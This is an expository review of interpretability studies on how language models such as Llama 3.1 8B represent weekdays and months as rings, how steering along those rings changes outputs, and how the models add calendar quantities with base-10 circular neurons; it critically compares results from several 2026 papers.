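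The scrambled week is harder to explain with the theory. After a prompt had placed the weekdays on a new ring, days linked on that ring lay far apart in calendar order. This made the calendar order a rough pattern on the new graph, so it should have faded. But in the experiment by Park and colleagues, the calendar ring still accounted for more of the variance than the new one. The proof describes the limit of infinite context and infinitely many layers, while Llama has 32 layers that keep adding to the original vector, and a strong arrangement from training can evidently survive them.

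In all of these derivations, the shape appears whether or not any later computation uses it. Word2vec has no later layers that could use a ring of months, and one round of averaging arranges random vectors in a grid before the model has predicted any words.

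## Moving activations around the weekday ring

Co-occurrence can give a model a ring of weekdays that no later layer uses. To test whether a day's position on the ring affects the output, researchers have to move the activation and see what changes. Three studies have done this, and each later one revises what the earlier work seemed to show. Engels and colleagues replaced one day with another. In May 2026, Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations gradually along a curve through the days and concluded that steering should follow such curves. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues moved activations in a similar way at a much earlier layer and concluded that only seven points on the ring are meaningful, one for each day.

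### Overwriting one day with another

Engels and colleagues used the calendar questions that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B could often answer, such as "Two days from Monday is". If the models use the ring to find the answer, replacing Monday's position with Thursday's should change the answer from Wednesday to Saturday.

The researchers first had to locate the ring at each layer. They reduced the activations at the weekday token to their top five principal components and fitted a circular probe. With the days numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the probe's target for day α is

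circle(α) = (cos(360°·α/7), sin(360°·α/7)).

Let W be the matrix that extracts the five components and P the fitted probe. The edited activation is

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺( circle(α′) − PWx̄ ),

where α′ is the new day, x̄ is the average activation over all the questions, and P⁺ carries a point on the circle back into the five components. The edit keeps nothing of the original activation. It starts from the average and shifts it, within a single plane, to the new day's place. Everything outside that plane has its average value, so a second copy of "Monday" elsewhere in the activation can't interfere. The edit also uses only the label "Thursday", not a recorded activation for Thursday.

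They made 294 such edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months, and scored each with a logit difference, the old answer's logit minus the new answer's. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. A negative difference means that the new answer scored higher.

In the early layers of both models, the edit worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one recorded from a question about the new day. The evidence was clearer for weekdays than for months. The edit also usually worked better than copying only the five principal components from the recorded activation, but that comparison is less informative because the copy left the rest of the original activation unchanged. Traces of the old day there could still affect the answer, while the ring edit averaged them out.

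The effect fell off around layers 15 to 17. Further patching showed that the models copy information about the day to the last token of the prompt in those layers, so changing the weekday token's activations in later layers has little effect.

A fitted probe can impose a circle on the days, even with only five components. A second version of the experiment largely avoids this problem by using the plane that the sparse-autoencoder search had already found in layer 8 of Mistral, using other text. Within a plane, a linear map can stretch, rotate or flip the points but can't change their order around the centre, so the circle fits only if the days are already in calendar order.

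At layer 8, the average logit difference between the old and new answers was −2.58 with the fitted probe and −2.01 with the sparse-autoencoder plane. The new answer was typically about 13 times as probable as the old one with the fitted probe, and about 7 times as probable with the plane. However, the plane transferred better to other layers. When the researchers applied both layer-8 probes to layer 6, the fitted one left the old and new answers about equally probable (a logit difference of 0.029), while the plane still gave −2.32.

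This is good evidence that both models use the weekday's position in the plane to answer these questions. Every edit put the activation at one of the seven weekday positions, so the evidence does not yet cover the positions between them.

### Positions off the ring

Engels and colleagues then tried positions the model would not normally produce. At layer 5 of Mistral, they placed the activation at 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, from zero to twice the ring's radius, and recorded which day got the highest logit. They did this for questions that added two, three, four or five days. They conclude that the angle encodes the day.

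A map of the most probable day can't show whether the model treats the angle as a continuous quantity. The map has seven regions, one for each day, whether the probabilities change gradually or suddenly at the borders.

Engels and colleagues used a different test for continuity, which involved no intervention. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", took the activations at layer 30, and plotted them in the plane of the unmodified weekdays. The "very early" points shifted towards the previous day and the "very late" points towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. They took this as evidence that the ring represents time continuously, with intermediate times at intermediate positions.

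The direction of the shifts fits that interpretation. But the plot doesn't show whether other phrases would move the points just as far, or whether Mistral uses the shift for anything.

### A ring of answers and a ring of outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues studied activations at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They chose a late layer so that the model would have finished computing the answer. They grouped prompts by answer, so their ring represents the day the model is about to name, whereas the ring in the patching experiments represented the day named in the question.

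The experiments used four tasks. In the weekday and month tasks, the model has to name the day or month up to seven steps after a given one. In the letter task, it has to name the letter one or two places after a given one. In the age task, it has to work out Bob's age from Alice's when Bob is up to ten years older. For each task, the researchers fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through every centroid. The weekday and month curves are closed loops, with the centroids ordered by their angles in the first two principal components rather than by the calendar. The letter and age curves are open, and the researchers supplied the order.

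They then built a matching curve from the model's outputs. For each question, they recorded the probability of every possible answer, plus one figure for all other tokens, and averaged these over the questions with the same answer. To compare two averages p and q, they used the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = (1/√2)·‖√p − √q‖ = √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)).

The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no answer in common. If a model always gives 80% to the right day and 10% to each of its neighbours, its predictions for Monday and Tuesday are 0.66 apart, those for Monday and Wednesday 0.95, and those for Monday and Thursday 1. A little probability on neighbouring days is therefore enough to bring the predictions for those days closer. Llama's outputs had this pattern, and they formed a ring in calendar order.

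The researchers compared the curves by measuring the distance between points along each one, adding up many short steps. The first two rows of the table show the resulting correlations, and the other rows show results from the steering experiments.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between distances along the two curves | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation between straight-line activation distance and distance along the output curve | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
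| Departure from the output curve, steering along the activation curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Departure from the output curve, steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| R² between the activation curve and the path found from outputs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| R² between the activation curve and a straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves have nearly the same geometry, apart from overall scale, but the correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. If the ages were evenly spaced along both curves, the distance between two ages along each curve would be proportional to the difference in years, and the correlation would be exactly 1 however differently the curves twisted. A correlation of 0.999 therefore mainly shows that the ages are fairly evenly spaced on both curves and in the same order, which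 the researchers supplied.

The second row compares a straight-line distance in one space with a distance along a curve in the other, and any strongly bent curve would lower that correlation. A fairer test of whether curves are necessary would compare straight-line distances in both spaces, because the direct Hellinger distance also levels off, at 1.

### Following the curve or cutting across it

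The steering experiments are more direct. For each pair of values, such as Tuesday and Friday, Wurgaft and colleagues placed the activation at 50 points along a route between the two centroids and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. The straight route was the line between the two centroids. The curved one was

s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁),

where t goes from 0 to 1, u₀ and u₁ are the two positions measured along the curve, and s converts a position into an activation.

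On the curved route, probability moved from each day to the next in order. On the straight route, it jumped from the starting day to the final one, skipping the days between. Near the middle of the straight route, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team works, has an interactive version of the weekday example that goes from Monday to Friday. Its straight route leads to predictions that aren't days.

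Part of this result follows from how the researchers built the curve. It passes exactly through the weekday centroids in order, and an activation placed at the Wednesday centroid, about three layers before the output, should make the model predict Wednesday. If the intervention works, moving along the curve should therefore produce the days in order. The outputs between the centroids are more informative than those at the centroids.

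The researchers measured how far each output along a route was from the nearest point on the output curve, then added up these distances. They used the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is closely related to the Hellinger distance. Averaged over the four tasks, the total for the straight route was 2.8 times the total for the curved one. They interpret this total as a measure of how natural the outputs are.

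However, the output curve is also an interpolation. An even split between Monday and Friday counts as unnatural because it is about 0.35 from a prediction of either day with full certainty, but an even split between Monday and Tuesday counts as natural because it lies close to the curve, even if Llama never produces one without intervention. The score therefore partly assumes that the stretches of the curve between days correspond to ordinary behaviour.

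On the curved route, the researchers changed only the top 64 principal components of each prompt's activation, while on the straight route they replaced the entire activation. Some of the difference in outputs could come from this rather than from the shape of the route.

Oozeer and colleagues repeated the comparison in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and confined both routes to the same 64 components. For weekdays, the departures were almost equal, at 0.1011 for the curve and 0.1014 for the straight line. But neither route steered the model well. Both ended on the intended day in only 29% of pairs, and a weekday was the top prediction at only about 5% of points.

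The month results are a better test, because both routes ended on the right month every time. The straight line was slightly closer to the output curve for months, at 0.1116 against 0.1152. It also did slightly better for ages and slightly worse for letters. The curved route still passed through most of the intermediate months and ages. The model version and prompt wording had also changed, so the cause of the different results is uncertain, but the 2.8-fold advantage in naturalness is not yet dependable.

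### Working backwards from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose 20 points along the output curve between two answers and searched for a path of activations that would produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line between the centroids and could change 32 principal components. It did not reward the path for being close to the activation curve.

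The path nevertheless ended up much closer to the activation curve than a straight line is, with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays, where 1 would be a perfect match. The match was weakest for ages, at 0.47. This is better evidence for the curve than the forward experiment, because the search could move in 32 directions and had only eight probabilities to match for weekdays, so many other paths might have worked. However, the R² covers only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so a path could move far in other directions without lowering its score.

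The same methods extend from curves to surfaces. The researchers gave Llama graph-tracing prompts of 2,048 words on a five-by-five grid and a nine-by-nine cylinder, and fitted a smooth sheet through the words' centroids. Distances along the activation sheet and the output sheet had a correlation of 0.99 on both graphs. For straight-line activation distances, the correlation was 0.90 on the grid and 0.81 on the cylinder. Steering along one dimension of the grid changed the row with little effect on the column, and steering along the other did the opposite. Steering in a straight line again produced jumps between the endpoints. As with letters and ages, the researchers supplied the coordinates, so the fitted sheet was bound to arrange the words correctly.

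### Steps at an early layer

A smooth curve through seven centroids always has points between them, whether or not those points mean anything to the model. Gupta and colleagues set out to test whether they do. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and fitted a closed spline through the weekday centroids at layer 2. They then steered the weekday token's activation around the spline in equal steps, using

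x = a + σ(u) − c,

where a is the original activation, c is the centroid of the day in the sentence, and σ(u) is the target point on the curve. Unlike the edit in the patching experiments, this one keeps everything else in the activation.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the outputs at the end of the sentence changed in steps. They hardly changed while the activation was near Monday, changed quickly in the gap, and settled again near Tuesday. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response. When the researchers steered at layer 2 and looked at each later layer, the contrast between days and gaps grew with depth.

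They also measured local sensitivity, which is how much the activation at layer 28 changes in response to a very small change at layer 2. They mapped it at 56 angles around the ring and 17 distances from its centre. The map had seven zones of low sensitivity, each centred on a weekday. These zones extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title.

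The table shows how many times more sensitive the model was between days than at them, for small changes in different directions.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| At random, at right angles to the weekday centroids | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

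The contrast is large only for movement along the ring. Over all directions combined, it is 12% in Llama and almost absent in GPT-2 XL, so the spokes are a smaller effect than they appear to be on the map.

Gupta and colleagues interpret the quiet zones using earlier perturbation studies, which found that ordinary activations tend to lie in stable regions where small changes have little effect. On that view, the model's own activations normally lie in the seven quiet zones, and the gaps contain activations it doesn't normally produce. They caution that nobody yet knows what causes these stable regions or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. The high sensitivity in the gaps might also be specific to this way of drawing the curve.

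Weekday names are separate words, so the steps might just reflect the model switching from one word to another. The choice of sentences reduces this problem, because the seven days together have only about 2% of the next-token probability at the end of a sentence like "On Monday, she missed her train". The researchers also removed all 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output. The response weakened, but the seven peaks remained.

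### Looking for something between the days

If the gaps represent intermediate values, some text should produce activations there. Text that mentions a time of day is the obvious candidate, because the original claim of continuity was based on time of day. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours for each weekday.

The first principal component almost entirely followed the hour of the clock time, while the weekday ring lay in the second and third components. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation among the average activations for different hours was outside the ring's plane.

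The small remainder shifted the days in the way Engels and colleagues had reported, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activations by similar amounts. If each day's 24 hours were spread evenly over its share of the circle, midnight would be about 26° from noon.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses the shift. They gave it prompts that stopped just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and calculated its average predicted hour. Moving the weekday activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. If the ring represented time continuously, the prediction should have changed by about 12 hours. Moving the activation the same distance along the direction that separates late from early, with the part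 along the ring removed, made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore responds to time information at this token, but that information is not in the ring. This is the clearest evidence against the ring being a continuous clock.

Late steering moves probability smoothly from one day to the next, so a point between Monday and Tuesday could instead represent uncertainty, as in "Monday or Tuesday". Gupta and colleagues tested this with their "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" prompts. They wrote 6,720 of these, covering all 21 pairs of days, and checked the results with five other wordings that included percentages and odds.

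When the wording was evenly balanced between two days, the activations moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of around the ring. As the wording came to favour the other day, between 76% and 95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke, farther from the centre again. The evidence comes mainly from days two or three apart, because the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly for neighbouring days. A position partway along Monday's spoke doesn't identify the other day, so if the model keeps track of that day, it must do so outside this plane or at another token.

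A result from Wurgaft and colleagues also suggests that uncertainty has its own dimension. They grouped weekday questions for the larger Llama 3.1 70B by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. The model was less certain when it had to add more days. The centroids formed a stack of rings, roughly a cylinder. Steering around the first three rings still moved through the days in order, but the predictions were more spread out on each successive ring.

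Activations from ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps either. They formed seven separate clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

### What layer and prompt explain

The rings in the three studies come from different stages of the computation.

| | Engels and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompts | "Two days from Monday is" | "What day is two days after Monday?" | "On Monday, she missed her train" |
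| Token changed | The weekday | The last token | The weekday |
| Layer | All layers for patching, 5 for the sweep | 28 | 2 |
| What the ring represents | The day in the question | The answer | The day mentioned |
| Response between days | Not measured | Smooth | Steps |

To find out which difference mattered, Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 again gave steps, and steering the last token at layer 28 again gave a smooth response. Along the ring, the model was 3.56 times as sensitive between days as at the days themselves, close to the 3.71 for the plain sentences. Since both the smooth and step-like results appeared on the same questions, the type of prompt is not the main reason they differ.

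The prompt matters more when interpreting the steps. In the arithmetic questions, the seven days together have about 74% of the probability at the answer position, so the model has to answer with a whole day. That requirement alone could produce steps, which is why the plain sentences are useful.

The effects of layer and token are hard to separate. Steering the weekday token produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never from layer 22 onwards. Steering the last token never worked before layer 18 and reached 83% success at layer 31. A ring of answers exists only near the end of the computation, where few layers remain to change how positions on the ring affect the output.

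Even so, steps in the output don't prove that the early ring is discrete. If a day's logit is k·cos(φ − θ), where φ is the angle of the activation and θ is the angle of the day, then every logit varies smoothly around the ring, but the output can still change in steps. Monday's probability two-fifths of the way from Monday to Tuesday is 68% if k is 10 and 98% if k is 50. When k is 50, the output stays on Monday for most of the first half of the gap and then switches quickly.

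The conversion into probabilities can't explain all the steps in Llama, because the pattern also appears in the activations at layer 28. But each of the many layers between 2 and 28 could sharpen a smooth input a little, which would explain why the pattern grows with depth. The steering results may therefore reflect how later layers process the ring more than what the ring contains.

The better argument for seven separate states is that the searches found nothing in the gaps. This evidence is also limited, because the web-text test covered only tokens that name a weekday, while the earlier search in Mistral had found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday. A gap might also represent something other than time of day or uncertainty. Still, anyone who claims that the ring is continuous now needs to name a quantity that varies along it and show that moving the activation changes that quantity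 in the output.

None of this weakens the patching result, which depends only on the seven weekday positions. It also doesn't settle the question for other curves. Gaps are expected with only seven values, and Gupta and colleagues suggest colour as a fairer test because it varies continuously. Ages and character counts have so many values that the spaces between centroids are small. For weekdays, steering halfway from Monday to Tuesday at a late layer can split the model's answer between the two days, but there is no evidence that the point between them represents midnight.

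## How Llama adds months and weekdays

Llama 3.1 8B appears to add six months to August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February in a separate step. Rotating half a turn around the ring of months would be more direct, because August and February are opposite each other on it. Moving a weekday's activation to another place on the ring changes a model's answer to a question such as "Two days from Monday is". This shows that the answer depends on the day's position, but not how the model gets from Monday to Wednesday.

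### Adding angles on a clock

The guess was reasonable because small networks do rotate around rings. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others worked out how a small transformer trained only on modular addition gets its answers. According to *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), the network was trained on only 30% of the possible pairs of numbers but eventually answered the other 70% perfectly. It gave each number an angle on a circle and added the angles. Zhong and colleagues named this the clock algorithm, because hours on a clock add the same way, so that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1.

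A network holds the cosine and sine of an angle, not the angle itself, so it needs the angle-addition identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α·cos β − sin α·sin β,

sin(α + β) = sin α·cos β + cos α·sin β.

For months, number January as 1 and allow 30° per month. August is then at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and six months is 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The identities give

cosine = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5,

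sine = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87.

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, the angle for February. In the last step, the network scores each month c by cos(420° − 30°·c). February scores 1, January and March score 0.87, and August scores −1. The network needs no extra step to go past December, because 420° and 60° are the same direction.

The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates. The midpoint method that Zhong and colleagues found in other networks, which they call the pizza algorithm, avoids this. In the example, the midpoint lies in the direction of 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420° again. The method needs only absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily. Its scores are scaled down by a factor of |cos((α − β)/2)|, which is zero for opposite points, so the method fails for them. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. One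 such network compensated by using several circles at once. Its accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three.

Later work disputes that these are two different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained circuits and concluded that both kinds of network use the same algorithm and equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers.

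On either view, every circle in a network that adds modulo 59 returns to its starting point after 59 steps. A language model that handled months this way would need circles that return to their starting points after 12 steps.

### Errors after December

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, published in May 2026, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B works like this. They gave it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and plain sums such as "6+8=".

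Llama was less accurate on month questions when the answer lay beyond December. It got every question right when the month's number plus the number of months to add came to 12 or less, 68% right for totals from 13 to 24, and 31% for totals from 25 to 36. Accuracy on hours fell in much the same way. If the model rotated around a ring, we would not expect this drop, because starting from November would be no harder than starting from January.

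These errors are only weak evidence because they depend on the prompt's wording, so better evidence has to come from inside the model. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) measured 95% accuracy for the same model on additions of one to twelve months. Their prompts began "Let's do some calendar math", and they counted only the twelve months as possible answers.

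### Searching for the month, the number and the sum

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method for finding the part of an activation that holds a particular quantity. Suppose they want to find the month that a question names:

1. Take two questions, such as "six months after October" and "two months after April".
2. Work out what the answer to the second question should be if only the month came from the first. Two months after October is December.
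3. Choose a few directions in the activation at one layer and token. Run the model on the second question, but replace the part of its activation along those directions with the part from the first question.
4. Adjust the directions to make "December" more probable, without changing the model's weights, and repeat with thousands of other pairs.
5. Test the final directions on new pairs and count how often the model gives the expected answer.

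If h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two questions, the replacement in step 3 is

h = h₂ + R(Rᵀh₁ − Rᵀh₂),

where the columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length one. Feucht and colleagues trained each search on 3,584 pairs and tested it on 512, using only questions that Llama answered correctly. They allowed up to eight directions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and sums, out of 4,096 dimensions.

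A layer-by-layer search at the last token of the prompt found that the number to add arrives at layer 15 and the month or day by layer 18. The MLP in layer 18 then combines the two. The table shows how often replacing the two inputs just before that MLP, or the result just after it, gave the expected answer.

| Task | Month, day, hour or first number | Number to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
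| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Replacing the month alone succeeds less often after the MLP, by about 80 percentage points. Feucht and colleagues searched separately for each task, yet the result appeared at the same layer every time. This suggests a shared mechanism, although the two inputs were harder to separate in plain sums.

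The ring of answers appears too late to produce the result. Feucht and colleagues trained circular probes like those used in the patching experiments and found the month ring at the month's own token in successive layers, but they found no reliable ring at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The probes covered only the top five principal components, so they could have missed a smaller ring at layer 18, and moving results between tasks is a better test.

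### Fourteen becomes February

If Llama answers calendar questions by ordinary addition, the result for "6+8=" should also work in a month question. Feucht and colleagues took the activation from such a sum at layer 18 and copied its component along the result directions into the activation for a month question. The model tended to answer "February", the month that 14 corresponds to. Across months, weekdays and hours, this kind of patch gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time, and for months it was about as accurate as the model on ordinary questions. The model answered with a month rather than the number 14, so later layers had converted the sum.

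In the reverse patch, copying the result for "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. The model gave the sum or the sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and the patch never made a month more probable. Results of 3 and 15 both mean March and would share a point on a ring of months, but patching them in produced different numbers. At layer 18, the model must therefore still represent the total, not just the resulting month.

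This method also recovered the correct sum in 63% of interventions on questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October." October is month 10, so the correct sum is 30, which corresponds to June. In many of these cases, the model had apparently added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month.

These patches also help with a weakness of distributed alignment search. Because the method searches for directions that change the output as intended, it might find an artificial route that the model doesn't normally use. Feucht and colleagues had trained the directions within each task, not to carry results from one task to another, so such a route would be unlikely to turn a month question into the right number.

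### Circles of ten instead of twelve

Llama still uses circles for this addition, but their periods suit decimal numbers instead of the calendar. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums to recover the sine and cosine of the total for every period up to 150. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied the probes for the shorter periods to month, weekday and hour questions, the activations fell into the same circles.

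Earlier work found similar circles in the helix for integers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that models add by rotating these circles. The table shows how this rotation works for 8 + 6, extending an example in Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. Each entry is a position on a circle, counted in steps from zero.

| Steps in a full turn | August (8) | Six | Fourteen | Two |
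|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| 12, for comparison | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Each row is a separate addition. On the circle of period 5, for example, 3 plus 1 is 4. Llama's circles distinguish 14 from 2, so the model converts 14 to February later. A circle of period 12 would put both numbers at the same point and give February immediately.

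The circles may also explain why 114 appears. Their periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same position on every circle, and something else has to indicate the hundreds. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may never represent the hundreds in calendar questions, where totals are always small.

To test whether the model uses these circles, they changed the positions on all the relevant ones at once. For a target total n and a circle of period T, they set the activation's coordinates to

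(10·r·cos(360°·n/T), 10·r·sin(360°·n/T)),

where r is the activation's original distance from the centre of that circle. "Four months after March" normally leads to 7 and July. Setting the circles to 6 should give June instead. Averaged over all the questions, probability did move to the intended months, days and hours.

The factor of 10 weakens this evidence because circles ten times their natural size lie far outside the model's usual range of activations. The experiment shows that later layers can use the circles, but not that circles of ordinary size determine the answer. Feucht and colleagues take the need for such a large factor as a sign that the circles may not fully override the rest of the computation. Results also varied by question. Steering largely failed on "three months after January" but worked for most targets on "seven months after January". In a footnote, Goodfire calls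 the account "compelling, but incomplete".

### Twenty-eight shared neurons

To find the neurons that compute the totals, Feucht and colleagues then selected those in the layer-18 MLP whose output vectors lay largely within the result directions for plain sums. They found only 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. Separate selections gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

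The researchers switched neurons off by setting their values to zero. The table shows accuracy for additions of up to one full cycle and for sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. For the "only the 28" column, they switched off all the other neurons in the layer-18 MLP and left the rest of the model unchanged.

| Task | Normal | Only the 28 in layer 18 | Without the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
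| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to these tasks. But the model's accuracy without them is still well above chance, so it has other ways of reaching an answer.

The neurons fall into groups by period. A neuron in the period-5 group responds in a pattern that repeats every five numbers, and its output lies mostly in the plane of the period-5 circle. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs takes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one weighted sum responds mainly to the hour in the question and the other to the number of hours to add. One neuron combines a signal for hours that are multiples of five with a signal for numbers of added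 hours that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five.

The angle-addition identities require this kind of multiplication. The output vectors of all the neurons in a group add up to a vector that points roughly to the right place on that group's circle, though no single neuron gives the total. This resembles running the clock algorithm on several decimal clocks at once.

Two of the neurons separate odd totals from even ones. Without them, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, such as from February to January and March, as expected if the period-2 circle keeps neighbouring numbers apart.

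### What the month ring does

The base-10 route is consistent with the earlier patching result, because the two concern different tokens and stages. The ring at the month's token encodes which month the question names. Engels and colleagues changed the month's position on this ring before the model had copied the information to the last token, so the rest of the computation proceeded as if the question had named another month. Their patch would have the same effect whether later layers rotated the ring or converted August to 8. Gupta and colleagues cite Llama's calendar arithmetic as a case where a model has a ring but doesn't compute with it. That is fair for the addition, but the model still uses the ring to identify the month.

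The ring of answers appears at the last token only after the addition. Wurgaft and colleagues steered activations around such a ring at layer 28, after the model had converted the total to a month or day. How the layers in between convert a total such as 14 to February is unknown, and Feucht and colleagues left that step for later work.

The first step, converting names to numbers, is also unclear for weekdays. Months behave as if January were 1, but patching weekday results into plain sums gave totals 4 too high, as if Monday were 5. When the researchers steered the circles, the best match came from counting Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They call this "messy" and don't claim to understand the numbering. They are more confident that weekday questions use the shared neurons, because accuracy fell sharply without those neurons.

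### Training the circles directly

In November 2026, Todd, Haklay and colleagues tested in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* whether better circles would improve Llama's answers. On the same month questions, but with totals of up to 96, the same model got only 36.3% right. They then added a small set of trainable weights to one early layer. In one version, they trained these weights on correct answers for totals up to 24. In another, they trained them without using the answers, only to move the average activations at layer 18 towards ideal circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 for the month and the number to add.

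| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 36.3% |
| Trained on correct answers | 71.9% |
| Trained on ideal circles | 73.3% |
| Trained on circles in random planes | 28.4% |
| Trained on ideal circles with the positions shuffled | 10.2% |
| Original model with the sharper circles patched in | 37.3% |

The first two trained versions each use the best of many settings. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings using only totals from 25 to 36, both versions scored 62.8%, so training on ideal circles was about as good as training on answers. Random planes and shuffled positions failed, which shows that the particular base-10 arrangement matters.

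In the last row, however, copying the sharper circles into the original model barely helped, so the training must also have improved something outside those planes. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most gave the original model most of the gain. These results, along with the strong push that steering needed, suggest that the circles are only part of the mechanism.

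Extra weights trained on correct answers helped only in the first 15 or so of Llama's 32 layers. This complicates the explanation that Llama often adds correctly and then fails to convert the total, because training a layer after the addition should then help too. Perhaps the sums at layer 18 are correct but not distinct enough for later layers to convert reliably, and training earlier layers makes them more distinct. Todd and colleagues did not test this directly.

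### Other models and other questions

Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B and shared several researchers, so the second extends the first but doesn't independently replicate it. Haim and McNamee found some support for the broader sequence in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, moving the activation of the named month changed the answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, while moving the last token's activation changed it mainly in the final third. The pattern was the same for weekdays and clock hours. All three models therefore seem to process the question in earlier layers and form the answer in later ones, but the experiment didn't test whether they compute a base-10 sum as an intermediate step.

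*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that symbolic sums, code and word problems share a compact set of neurons, with the most overlap among the top 50 to 100 in each layer. This makes it more plausible that models reuse one addition mechanism in several settings. But *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a Llama 3.2 1B model, fine-tuned on arithmetic, in which probes could read the last digit of each number being added but found almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. So even a related model may lack the circles that Llama 3.1 8B uses for totals.

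Feucht and colleagues also used a narrow set of questions, short prompts that add a stated number to a month, weekday or hour. The 28 neurons still mattered for reworded questions, but the researchers did not test subtraction, as in "What month is four months before July?", or questions about the gap between two months. Llama could handle those differently.

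## Whether the graph shape helps the model predict

The shapes that form during graph tracing may help the model predict less than they first seemed to, like the month ring in Llama's calendar arithmetic. Park and colleagues saw the grid appear in the activations shortly before accuracy began to climb, and concluded that the rearrangement allows the model to perform the task. In ICLR Blogposts, Arditi replied that the model solves the task with a known copying mechanism, the induction circuit, and that the grid is a by-product. Other researchers have since removed the shape from the activations, mixed two graphs in one prompt, and tested models on questions that simple copying can't answer.

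### Moving a word to another place on the graph

Park and colleagues supported their claim with a small intervention as well as the timing evidence. They took the activation of the last word in the prompt and changed only its values on the first two or three principal components, replacing them with those of another word's centroid. If later layers get the word's position from these components, the model should now predict neighbours of the other word. The table shows how often its top prediction was one of these neighbours, over 1,000 prompts with each of the other words used as a target.

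| Change to the last activation | Ring | Grid | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components moved | 61% | 57% | 30% |
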